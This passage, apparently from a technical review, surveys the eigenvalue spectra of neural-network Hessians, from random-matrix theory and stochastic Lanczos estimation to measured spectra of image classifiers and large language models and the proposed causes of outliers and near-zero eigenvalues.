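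For the variance, the rule for S-transforms reduces to an addition. The variance of the squared singular values, divided by their squared mean, adds up over the factors. A square Gaussian weight matrix contributes 1. A random orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles, contributes 0. If a fraction s of the units have slope 1 and the rest have slope 0, the activation contributes (1 − s)/s. For ReLUs s is ½, so every layer adds 1 even when the weights are orthogonal. Hard tanh, which passes signals between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest, can have s close to 1 if the signals are small. The formulas give these squared singular values for 200 layers with χ = 1, where the mean is always 1:

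| Weights | Activation | Variance | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | none (linear) | 200 | 545 |
| Gaussian | ReLU | 400 | 1,090 |
| Orthogonal | ReLU | 200 | 542 |
| Orthogonal | hard tanh, s = 0.995 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Orthogonal | none (linear) | 0 | 1 |

Dynamical isometry means that all the singular values stay close to 1. ReLU networks cannot satisfy it at large depth. Networks with orthogonal weights and hard tanh activations can satisfy it if 1 − s is at most about 1/D, which makes them almost linear at initialisation.

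Pennington and colleagues tested the effect on training with 200-layer networks of 400 units per layer on CIFAR-10, tuning the learning rate separately for each of four optimisers. Orthogonal tanh networks close to isometry learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks, although χ was 1 in both. The best learning rate for the orthogonal tanh networks fell as 1/D.

The structure of G explains this 1/D. Under isometry, each of the D layers contributes nearly the same multiple of the identity matrix to the sum over layers. Hayase and Karakida (2020), in *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry*, proved that the non-zero eigenvalues for a single example then cluster near D times the mean squared activation, once the loss is divided by the width. This sets a learning-rate limit of about 2/D for inputs of unit mean square. They trained hard-tanh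 networks one example at a time on 500 images from FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10, and the accuracy collapsed near this limit. The theory covers only one example at a time, and in their simulations with many examples the largest eigenvalue of G no longer followed it.

Isometry also doesn't remove the effect of uneven data on the spectrum. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* expresses G for a deep linear network in terms of Σ and the products of the weight matrices before and after each layer. If all the layers have equal width and orthogonal weights, these products don't affect the eigenvalues, and the non-zero eigenvalues of G are D times those of Σ, each repeated K times. If the inputs have 1,000 times more variance in one direction than in another, the corresponding eigenvalues of G also differ by a factor of 1,000, at any depth.

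### More classes, smaller off-diagonal blocks

The number of classes affects how strongly different groups of weights interact. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, grouped the weights by the unit they feed, which divides the Hessian into blocks. The diagonal blocks contain the second derivatives for pairs of weights in the same group, and the off-diagonal blocks contain those for pairs in different groups.

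For a linear classifier with squared error, the off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian are zero because each output's error depends only on its own weights. With cross-entropy, the diagonal block for class i is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xxᵀ over the examples, and the block linking classes i and j is minus the average of pᵢpⱼxxᵀ. If every probability is 1/K, the off-diagonal blocks are smaller in magnitude than the diagonal blocks by a factor of K − 1. The Hessian's eigenvalues are then those of the input covariance divided by K, each repeated K − 1 times, and the rest are zero.

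Random initial scores make the probabilities unequal, which changes the constant. Dong and colleagues let the number of examples N and the input dimension d grow together with d/N → γ. For large K, the ratio of the blocks' Frobenius norms approaches

(1/K) √((γe² + 1)/(γe + 1))

or about 1.5/K when d = N. The factors of e come from the scores, which are Gaussian with variance 1, so that the average of pᵢ² is e/K² instead of 1/K². The main difficulty in the proof was that the probabilities depend on the same inputs x that they multiply. Dong and colleagues replaced those inputs step by step with an independent copy and showed that the spectrum does not change in the limit. They could then apply a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law.

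For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the ratios of off-diagonal to diagonal norms shrink at these rates:

| Blocks | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Between output units | exactly 0 | 1/K |
| Between hidden units | 1/√K | 1/√K |

Under the squared error, the Hessian block linking two hidden units contains the products of their outgoing weights, summed over the K classes. This sum grows as √K for two different units, because the terms have random signs, and as K for a unit with itself, because all the terms are positive.

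In simulations of the linear classifier with N = d = 1000, Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 random cases for each K, and the norms clustered around the predicted values. For the hidden layer under the cross-entropy loss, with N = d = 300, the ratio also fell at the predicted rate. The blocks were clear with 500 classes and absent with 2, however many clusters the input data had. This corrects a 2004 explanation, based on experiments with only two classes, that attributed the blocks to the cross-entropy loss.

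The rates compare one off-diagonal block with one diagonal block, but a hidden layer of m units has m − 1 times as many off-diagonal blocks as diagonal ones. The norm of the whole off-diagonal part relative to the diagonal part is therefore of order √(m/K), which is small only if there are many more classes than hidden units. The theorem keeps m fixed as K grows, and the networks in the experiments had 8 hidden units. With m = K and N = d, the constants for the squared error give an off-diagonal norm about 65 per cent as large as the diagonal one. Language models choose among 100,000 or more tokens, so the result is most relevant to their output layer.

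Dong and colleagues call the effect of K a "static force" because it comes from the architecture and is present before training. In networks trained to convergence on Gaussian data with 500 classes, the block structure within each layer persisted under both losses. They also describe a "dynamic force", which comes from training and acts on the blocks linking the hidden layer to the output layer. Under cross-entropy loss, these blocks start with periodic stripes that fade as the network learns. They attribute the fading to the errors p − y, which multiply the entries and shrink during training. Their formula for these blocks contains only the residual part S, but the Gauss–Newton part also contributes, and it too shrinks as the predictions become certain.

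## What do measured spectra look like, from small networks to language models?

The theories described so far predict the whole spectrum, but researchers have computed exact spectra only for networks with thousands of weights. For larger networks, they estimate the spectrum by multiplying the Hessian by a limited number of vectors, which they can do without constructing the full matrix.

### Measuring a spectrum without the matrix

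The Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v:

Hv = d/dε g(θ + εv), taken at ε = 0

The software that computes gradients can also compute this derivative exactly. According to *Taming Curvature* (2026), this takes roughly as much compute as two backward passes. A backward pass computes one gradient. A cruder method computes the gradient at θ + εv and θ − εv for a small ε and divides the difference by 2ε.

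Such products are enough to find the sharpness. Multiplying a random vector by H again and again stretches it most along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, until hardly anything else remains. For the whole density, researchers use stochastic Lanczos quadrature, a method that numerical analysts had known for decades. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) scaled it up to networks with more than ten million weights in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*. It has six steps:

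1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁.
2. Compute Hq₁ and record a₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, the curvature along q₁. Subtract a₁q₁, record the length b₁ of what is left, and scale it to length 1 to get q₂.
3. Repeat until there are m vectors, each time subtracting the components along all the earlier ones.
4. Write the numbers a₁, …, a_m on the diagonal of a small m × m matrix T, and b₁, …, b_{m−1} on either side of it.
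5. Find the eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values. The weight of each is the square of the first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1.
6. Replace each Ritz value with a narrow Gaussian of that weight. Average over several starting vectors if the budget allows.

The squared component of a random unit vector along any eigenvector averages 1/P, so a Ritz value of weight ω represents about ωP eigenvalues. Suppose ten of a million eigenvalues equal 100 and the rest equal 0. Two steps then return 0 and 100, and the weight on 100 is about 0.00001, which corresponds to ten eigenvalues. If the rest are instead spread between −1 and 1, the method needs a few more steps to place the value at 100 and many more to show the shape of the spread.

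The method therefore finds the extremes of the spectrum first. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Because the Hessian has large eigenvalues of both signs, the method has to find both ends before it reaches the middle, which in effect halves m.

Rounding errors also make the vectors gradually lose orthogonality, so eigenvalues that the method has already found reappear as spurious copies, known as ghosts. Storing every vector and repeatedly subtracting each new vector's components along the earlier ones prevents this, but it takes as much memory as m copies of the model. Ghorbani and colleagues did this with m = 90. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, kept only three vectors at a time and accepted the ghosts.

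Ghorbani and colleagues checked their estimate against the exact spectrum of a network with 15,910 weights. Each density curve has a total area of 1, and the area between the two was about 0.0012. But they had smoothed both curves with a Gaussian about 0.003 wide, so the estimate cannot distinguish an eigenvalue of 0.001 from zero.

### Exact spectra of small networks

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun published the first of these measurements in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016). They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs on 1,000 MNIST images and computed every eigenvalue. With ten hidden units, such a network has 7,960 weights. After training, most of the eigenvalues were at or near zero, and adding hidden units only increased the number of eigenvalues there.

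To see how the data affect the spectrum, they trained networks of 18 to 434 weights to separate two Gaussian clusters of points in the plane. Two eigenvalues were separate from the rest at every network size, with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss. When they widened the clusters so that the two overlapped, those eigenvalues grew by far more than they had varied across 5,000 random starting points. They concluded that the network's size determines the bulk and the data determine the outliers.

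The data also affect the spectrum before training. When Sagun, Bottou and LeCun replaced the MNIST images with random patterns, the initial spectrum looked very different. The spin-glass model omits this effect because its disorder has the same distribution for every data set.

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, then varied the number of classes. Their networks had two hidden layers of 30 units and between 4,000 and 5,500 weights. The inputs came from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters, one per class. In each case the number of eigenvalues above the gap equalled the number of classes. Training with larger mini-batches made these outliers larger but did not change their number. Some negative eigenvalues remained at the end of training, but they were much smaller in magnitude than the outliers.

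Eigenvalues are already concentrated near zero before training, and training pushes them closer to it. In very wide networks with a fixed training set, nearly all the eigenvalues are zero at initialisation. A 2026 paper by Arjevani, also called *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, proves a similar result for the two-cluster problem in networks with two wide hidden layers of ReLUs.

### Image classifiers with millions of weights

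The results on small networks did not show whether the pattern holds in networks of practical size. Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum of ResNet-32, a 32-layer residual network with about 460,000 weights, as it trained on CIFAR-10. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at initialisation but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1 per cent of the training run. After that the spectrum kept its overall shape, with more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues close to zero and fewer than 46 further away.

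These measurements cannot give the index, the quantity that the spin-glass and random-matrix theories predict most sharply. Nearly all the eigenvalues lie so close to zero that the smoothing hides their signs. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the total size of the positive and negative eigenvalues instead. The sums of their squares at the end of training, on a common scale, were:

| Network and data | Positive eigenvalues | Negative eigenvalues |
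|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.179 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 0.036 | 0.025 |

On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the sums of absolute values were almost equal, 0.449 against 0.434, so the positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancelled in the trace. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the small negative eigenvalues in earlier work were an artefact of tiny data sets, which a network can fit perfectly. A ResNet-18 can't fit ImageNet perfectly, so its errors stay large, and so the residual part S does too.

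The width of the bulk depends on the training schedule. Lowering the learning rate of ResNet-32 at step 40,000 shrank the large eigenvalues and reduced the density everywhere except in a tiny interval around zero. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a lower learning rate lets gradient descent settle in sharper regions of the loss surface.

#### Which part supplies what

Papyan measured the Hessian, G and S separately in VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million weights. He trained it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and similar data sets, with 10 to 5,000 images per class. On MNIST, the outliers of the Hessian appeared at almost the same positions in the spectrum of G, and S had no outliers. The bulk of the training Hessian closely followed that of S, while the bulk of G was much narrower. On test images, G and S had bulks of comparable width, and the upper tail of the Hessian came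 from G.

This conflicts with an argument by Sagun and colleagues. They reasoned that near the end of training, the errors should be uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs, so the terms of S should average out and leave H close to G. Papyan found that S was never negligible. On CIFAR-10, G grew during the first epochs (passes through the data), peaked around when the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until it was negligible next to S.

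The two findings are consistent because G approximates the outlier eigenvalues of H well during much of training but approximates the bulk poorly.

The bulk of G has two humps, which moved apart during training and closer together when Papyan added images. Both the outliers and the two humps arise from how the gradients group by class.

#### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread over the current mini-batch. Ghorbani and colleagues added it to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest eigenvalues stood far from the bulk in networks without batch normalisation and much closer in networks with it, so the rule of one outlier per class depends on the architecture.

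Their most telling test changed only the statistics used for normalisation. When ResNet-32 used the mean and spread over the whole data set instead of the mini-batch, the outliers returned and training slowed sharply, although the largest eigenvalue stayed about the same. So the largest eigenvalue alone does not determine how hard a network is to train. In the networks without batch normalisation, almost all the gradient lay along the outlier eigenvectors, so gradient steps hardly moved the weights along the many flat directions, even though the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the sum of absolute eigenvalues.

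Papyan's VGG11 also used batch normalisation, and the outliers in its spectrum were still clearly visible. Batch normalisation seems to shrink the gap between the outliers and the bulk without always closing it.

### Language models

In a language model, the classes are the tokens, the words and pieces of words it chooses from at each step. A single vector the size of the weights can fill several GPUs, so stochastic Lanczos runs on language models have either used few iterations or been confined to small models. *WinQ* (2026), for example, estimated the spectrum from the loss on 200,000 tokens.

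In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) measured the Hessian spectrum of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its own larger model. Each Hessian-vector product took three hours on eight GPUs. He did not store the Lanczos vectors, and he ran only ten steps because several ghost eigenvalues had appeared by step 25 on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

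On Wikipedia text, the Ritz values ran from about −82,000 to 21,000. Nine of the ten had a combined weight of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to about 50 eigenvalues. The tenth, at 0.0145, represented all the other 70 billion. On a sample of news text, this tenth value was about 10⁻⁶. Granziol points out that ten steps cannot show whether the Hessian has eigenvalues that are exactly zero or only very small.

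The large negative eigenvalues surprised Granziol, since a trained model should not have steep directions of descent left. Some of them may be spurious. In the news sample, two of the five negative Ritz values had less than a thousandth of the weight that one real eigenvalue should have, which Granziol elsewhere treats as a sign of a spurious value, or "ghost". Even a real one would describe the loss only very close to the trained weights. With an eigenvalue of −82,000, the curvature alone predicts that a step of length 0.01 along the eigenvector would lower the loss by about 4, which is more than a good language model's total loss on ordinary text.

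The choice of text may explain part of the result. Granziol also studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. In a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, the negative eigenvalues vanished when he used a larger sample of the Pile but remained when he used Wikipedia text. He treats Wikipedia as data the model had not trained on, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia, so the model may have trained on some of that text.

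The largest model that Granziol and Juarev (2026) measured in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* is an open OpenAI model with 120 billion weights. They again ran ten steps without storing the vectors, on Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens, and again found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They read these as a sign that the model had not memorised the text, and suggested a link to the false statements that language models make. They also called the plot "only indicative", because OpenAI has not published what the model trained on. The loss they measured differs from the one OpenAI minimised, so the curvature there need not be positive. The spectrum is good evidence for the extremes on this text, but gives almost no information about the bulk.

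Meterez and colleagues used a smaller model so that they could compute more of its spectrum. They trained a transformer language model on 3 billion tokens of web text, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. It has 150 million weights, or 168 million including the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps and stored every vector, which took about 750 GB across 16 GPUs. They computed each Hessian-vector product over 10 million tokens, and a check with 100 million gave the same spectrum.

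| Measurement | Weights | Lanczos steps | Smallest eigenvalue in reach, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 460,000 to tens of millions | 90 | 1/8,100 |
| Papyan | 28 million | 128 | 1/16,000 |
| Granziol | 70 billion | 10 | 1/100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | 1/100 |
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | 1/1,400,000 |

The last column applies the rule of thumb and is a best case, because some steps are wasted on ghosts and others go to the Hessian's negative eigenvalues.

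For models trained with mini-batches of 1 or 64 sequences, the spectrum split into a head and a tail at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue, which matches the vocabulary size. This resembles the one outlier per class in image classifiers. The eigenvectors of the head lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the network's internal vector into one score per token. At 1,024 sequences per mini-batch, the split disappeared. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its gradient. They study the Hessian with and without this rescaling, which can cancel the head entirely when mini-batches are large.

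Beyond the head, the eigenvalues follow a power law. If λᵢ is the i-th largest eigenvalue, then

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), with α ≈ 0.96 for G and α ≈ 0.65 for H

The exponents were the same for all three batch sizes, with and without Adam's rescaling, and the spectra hardly changed between the middle and the end of training. When Meterez and colleagues multiplied each model's tail by a constant, the tails coincided.

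The fit covers roughly the 100,000th to the 10 millionth eigenvalue, so it leaves out about 94 per cent of the spectrum. The estimate for H is less certain than the one for G. All the models had the same size, architecture and optimiser, so the evidence that the tail is universal covers only batch size, training time and rescaling.

This model also has negative eigenvalues. After Adam's rescaling, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is units that almost never switch on, whose average gradient is so close to zero that dividing by it inflates the curvature. In that case the optimiser would be producing these eigenvalues, which would not explain the negative eigenvalues that Granziol and Juarev found without rescaling. In the Hessian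 without rescaling, the largest eigenvalues agreed with those of G, as they had in Papyan's image classifiers.

### Which shapes resemble a semicircle or a Marchenko–Pastur law

None of the measured full-Hessian spectra of trained networks follows either law. Both laws have a sharp edge and no outliers, whereas these spectra have outliers, a peak at zero and long tails.

**The spectrum of S is nearly symmetric, but it is not a semicircle.** In VGG11, Papyan found the spectrum of S on test images almost perfectly symmetric about zero, as the random-matrix models assume. But its density fell off as |λ|^(−2.7) over part of its range, and as |λ|^(−2.2) when he estimated the spectrum of the logarithm instead. A density that falls as |λ|^(−s) corresponds to λᵢ ∝ i^(−1/(s−1)), so his fits give α between 0.59 and 0.83. The tail of the language model's Hessian has α = 0.65, which is within that range.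 The agreement may be a coincidence because the networks and data are so different, but we would expect it if S dominates the bulk in both.

**G does not follow a Marchenko–Pastur law.** For the language model, 10 million tokens with 8,192 possible outputs each give a capacity ratio φ of about 0.002. A Wishart matrix with that ratio has all its eigenvalues within about 10 per cent of their mean, but the eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues measured span six orders of magnitude.

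The spectrum closest to a semicircle came from Granziol's test of a trained model with 1.5 billion weights on random tokens. On this input, the spectrum had a large peak near zero, a bounded range and no outliers, and in one case it looked like a distorted semicircle. On news text, the same model's spectrum had outliers and a tail like a power law, and the number of outliers rose with the amount of text.

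A spectrum can also look random because the measurement failed. Granziol and Juarev approximated Hessian-vector products using the difference between gradients at two points a small step ε apart. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. If it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, outliers appeared only for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², they vanished and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. The run on 120 billion weights used ε = 10⁻⁴, the lower end of the range that worked for the Pythia model.

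The same problem may affect Granziol and Juarev's test of whether the Hessian splits into separate blocks for each layer. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then repeated the calculation without the curvature between layers. In a model with 0.6 billion weights and 28 layers, the two results had a relative error of 0.94 and a cosine similarity of 0.31. A GOE matrix cut into 28 equal blocks would give 0.98 and 0.19, so by this measure the Hessian is nearly as unstructured as a random matrix. In a model with 1.3 billion weights that they had fine-tuned on code, the figures were 1.21 and 0.004. They take this as evidence of strong coupling between layers, but rounding noise could produce much the same result, because two unrelated vectors of equal length have a relative error of 1.41 and a cosine similarity of zero.

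## Why is most of the spectrum near zero while a few eigenvalues stand apart?

Papyan's measurements on VGG11 showed that the Hessian's outliers come from the Gauss–Newton part G, and most of the width of its bulk comes from the residual part S. They do not explain why G has a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. Proposed causes include a signal that rises above noise, the classes in the data, the depth of the network, and symmetries that the network shares with its data.

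### When a signal separates from noise

A standard random-matrix model of a bulk with an outlier adds a rank-one signal to a noise matrix. Let W be a large GOE matrix whose eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution from −2 to 2, and let v be a fixed unit vector. The model is W + θvvᵀ, where the signal θvvᵀ has one non-zero eigenvalue, θ.

If λ is an eigenvalue of this sum with eigenvector x, then (λ − W)x = θ(vᵀx)v. When λ lies outside the semicircle, λ − W has an inverse. Multiplying both sides by the inverse and then by vᵀ leaves a factor vᵀx on each side, and cancelling it gives

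1 = θ vᵀ(λ − W)⁻¹v

Since v has no special relation to the eigenvectors of W, vᵀ(λ − W)⁻¹v is close to the average of 1/(λ − μ) over the eigenvalues μ of W. This average is the function g(λ) from the derivation of the semicircle law, so an outlier must satisfy g(λ) = 1/θ. Above the semicircle, g falls from 1 at λ = 2 towards zero. If θ is below 1, g never reaches 1/θ and there is no outlier. If θ is above 1, the relation λ = g + 1/g puts the outlier at

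λ = θ + 1/θ

The same method gives the squared cosine of the angle between v and the outlier's eigenvector, which is 1 − 1/θ².

| Signal strength θ | Largest eigenvalue | Squared cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

The change at θ = 1 is the BBP transition, which also determined when gradient descent found the hidden vector in Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' model. A signal below the threshold does not move the edge of the spectrum. Above the threshold, the noise pushes the outlier beyond θ and tilts its eigenvector away from v. When several signals are at right angles to one another, each follows the same rule.

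### Clustered gradients

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, applied this picture to classifiers. They first treated G as the signal and S as the noise, so the outliers stay separate from the bulk if S is weak enough. They then dropped S and looked for both signal and noise within G.

Fort and Ganguli measured the angles between the gradients that make up G, one for each pair of class score and example. They did this before and after training, in fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU and tanh units. Gradients of the same score on different images pointed in similar directions, and slightly more so when the images belonged to that score's class. Gradients of different scores were almost at right angles.

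The architecture alone produces some of this clustering. The gradient of score k with respect to the output-layer weights contains the last hidden layer's activations in row k and zeros elsewhere. These gradients are therefore orthogonal for different scores, and for the same score on two images they have the same cosine as the two activation vectors. That cosine is never negative because ReLU activations are never negative. In a wide random ReLU layer, even two orthogonal inputs have activations with a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32.

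Fort and Ganguli modelled the gradient of score k on example i as cₖ + eᵢₖ, where cₖ is common to all examples and eᵢₖ is specific to one. They drew both from independent Gaussians. The products of c and e average out, which leaves

G ≈ Σₖₗ Qₖₗ cₖcₗᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖₗ (Aᵢ)ₖₗ eᵢₖeᵢₗᵀ

Here Aᵢ is diag(p) − ppᵀ for example i, and Q is the average of Aᵢ over the examples. The first sum is the signal, and its rank is at most K, however many weights or examples there are.

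Fort and Ganguli simulated the model with 1,000 weights, 300 examples and 10 classes, and chose the variances so that gradients of the same score on different examples had an average cosine of 0.67, as in their real networks. The spectrum had a bulk and nine outliers, and 71 per cent of the gradient's squared length lay along the top ten eigenvectors. There are nine outliers rather than ten because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Q maps the vector of ones to zero. Fort and Ganguli suggested that common gradients cₖ of different lengths would give a tenth outlier, but Q has rank at most nine whatever their lengths, so the signal cannot produce one.

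The noise in this model is too weak to hide the outliers. If the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, nine eigenvalues of the signal are about 0.1, in units where each cₖ has length 1, and the noise follows a Marchenko–Pastur law whose upper edge is near 0.0011. Repeating the BBP calculation with this law shows that a signal eigenvalue produces an outlier if it exceeds about 0.0004. The outliers would disappear only if the average cosine fell below about 0.01. If anything hides them in a real network, it is more likely to be S, which the model leaves out.

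### Class means

Papyan took G apart exactly instead of modelling it. For the cross-entropy, G is a weighted average of ggᵀ over would-be gradients g. Each g is the gradient that an example of class c would contribute if its label were c′, and its weight is the probability that the network gives to c′. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, averaged these gradients over the examples with the same c and c′, then over the wrong labels c′ ≠ c, and then over the classes. Each level of averaging accounts for one feature of the spectrum:

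| Source | Number of eigenvalues | With 10 classes | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all classes | 1 | 1 | Largest outlier |
| Differences between class means | K − 1 | 9 | Other outliers |
| Differences between wrong labels within a class | K(K − 2) | 80 | Small separate group |
| Differences between examples | the rest | the rest | Main bulk of G |

The gradients for the correct labels add a fourth term, which is close to zero at the end of training. In his general description, Papyan counts K(K − 1) eigenvalues in the separate group, but subtracting the class means removes K dimensions, and his plots of the spectrum use K(K − 2).

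The class means also predict the size of the outliers. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) used an earlier version of the decomposition to estimate the top K eigenvalues of G from the K × K matrix of inner products between class means. Papyan tested three image classifiers on three data sets with 10 to 5,000 images per class. The true outliers were slightly larger than the estimates. They could not be smaller, because the terms left out of the estimate have no negative eigenvalues. Papyan linked the difference to random-matrix theory, which predicts that adding noise to a signal shifts the outliers outward.

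He also subtracted the terms one at a time from the G of a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, and each time the matching feature disappeared from the spectrum. This is weaker evidence than the estimate of the outliers' size, because subtracting part of a matrix usually removes the eigenvalues that part contributes. In this test, the group of eigenvalues from the wrong labels lay to the left of the main bulk, while in the general pattern it lies to the right.

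Fort and Ganguli's gradients cluster by score, whereas Papyan's cluster by the true class. Both patterns follow from the formula for the gradient an example would have if its label were c′, which is the probability-weighted average of all the score gradients minus the gradient of score c′. Early in training the probabilities are nearly equal, so the average is about the same for every class and these gradients group by c′. When the network is almost certain of the true class c, the average is close to the gradient of score c. The gradients for all the wrong labels share this term, so they group by c. Papyan observed this switch in networks trained on ImageNet, around epoch 10 for VGG16 and epoch 18 for ResNet-50.

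The calculation also shows that a K-th outlier can come from a nonzero average of the class means. If a score's common gradient is the same for images of every class, as in Fort and Ganguli's model, the class means cancel when averaged over balanced classes. The average is nonzero only if a score's gradient also depends on the class of the image. Their finding that gradients cluster more tightly within a class is evidence of this dependence.

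### Depth

A gap can also appear without noise or classes. Deng, Liao and colleagues (*Depth, Not Data*, 2026) studied deep linear networks trained with squared error on whitened inputs. The target is a linear map with r singular values equal to 1 and the rest 0. The initial weights are aligned with the target, and all D layers start with the same singular values.

Once the network fits the target, H equals G, which measures how fast the overall map W_D⋯W₁ changes with the weights. Every change in the map combines an output direction with an input direction, and the number of layers that can produce the change sets the curvature:

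- If the target uses both directions, every layer can produce the change. The curvature adds up over the layers to D.
- If the target uses only the output direction, only the first layer can produce it. If it uses only the input direction, only the last layer can. The curvature is 1 in both cases.
- If the target uses neither direction, no single layer can produce the change, and it adds only zeros to the spectrum.

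For a network with D layers, d inputs and K outputs, where d is at most K, r² eigenvalues equal D and r(d + K − 2r) equal 1. Deng and colleagues simulated a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units, 16 outputs and r = 4. For its 920 weights, the theory predicts 16 large eigenvalues, 72 smaller ones and 832 zeros. Both non-zero groups had the predicted sizes, and the large eigenvalues were about 3 times the smaller ones, matching the three layers. The ratio also followed the number of layers, from two to seven, in networks with tanh activations, which the proof does not cover.

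The result shows that a gap can arise without uneven inputs. The data still matter, because the rank of the target determines which directions gain the factor D. If the target uses every input and output direction and d equals K, all the non-zero eigenvalues equal D and there is no gap.

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* gives a formula that contains Deng and colleagues' result as a special case. If all the layers have the same singular values and each layer's singular vectors align with those of the next, then for whitened inputs each pair of singular values σᵢ and σⱼ gives the eigenvalue

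σᵢ^(2(D−1)) + σᵢ^(2(D−2)) σⱼ² + … + σⱼ^(2(D−1))

with one term for each layer. If both singular values are 1, the sum is D, and if one is 1 and the other 0, it is 1. Unequal singular values fill the space between. With three layers and squared singular values of 1, ½ and 0, the non-zero eigenvalues are 3, 1.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.25, which no longer form two groups. By this formula, the groups stay apart only if the largest and smallest non-zero singular values of the overall map differ by a factor of less than D^(D/(2(D−1))). The limit is about 2.3 for three layers and 3.6 for ten.

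The paper states that the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most the square of the smallest layer width. This bound is too low because it omits pairs in which one singular value is zero. For example, the network f = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) has a smallest width of 1, but for whitened inputs G has two non-zero eigenvalues, a² + w₁² + w₂² and a².

Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. The paper finds that with such data the sharpness stays near its single-layer value, without the factor D. A likely reason is that the directions in which images vary most are not the ones that best predict the labels, so only the first layer responds strongly to the high-variance directions.

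The sharpness also depends on the labels. With whitened inputs of unit variance and a perfect fit, it is Dα^(1−1/D), where D is the number of layers and α is the share of examples in the largest class. For two layers, this is 0.63 with ten equal classes and 1.41 when one class has half the examples. In experiments, the sharpness still rose with α with ordinary unaligned initial weights and with tanh units, but the relation did not hold on raw images.

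Depth can therefore widen a gap by only a factor of D, which is far too little to explain a spread of six orders of magnitude in a language model's eigenvalues.

### Directions that change nothing

Of the 920 eigenvalues in Deng and colleagues' example, 832 are zero because the network has far more weights than it needs to represent its function. A linear network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights, but its output depends only on the product W₂W₁, a matrix of 7,840 numbers. When the network fits the data perfectly, at least 71,560 eigenvalues, or 90 per cent, are zero, regardless of the number of images.

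Some of these zeros come from symmetries. Mixing the hidden units with any invertible matrix R, so that W₁ becomes RW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂R⁻¹, leaves the output unchanged. This symmetry accounts for 10,000 of the 71,560 zeros in the linear example. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, attributes the bulk to such operations and proposes that nonlinear networks inherit approximate versions of them. The exact symmetries of a ReLU network account for far fewer zeros. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, but this gives only one direction per hidden unit, or 100 here.

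Arjevani's *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that many other directions can be flat. In a ReLU network with one output, d inputs and two hidden layers of d units, every unit in the second hidden layer is always on if all the weights and biases feeding that layer are positive. The output then depends on the weights W₂ only through the product W₃W₂. Changes to W₂ that leave this product unchanged don't affect the output, and at least d(d − 1) Hessian eigenvalues are zero at almost every such point, whether or not the gradient is zero. With d = 50, that is 2,450 of the 5,151 eigenvalues, for any data and any loss. Random initial weights almost never satisfy the condition, and the zeros disappear when a smooth activation function replaces the ReLU.

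### Outliers as the remains of a symmetry

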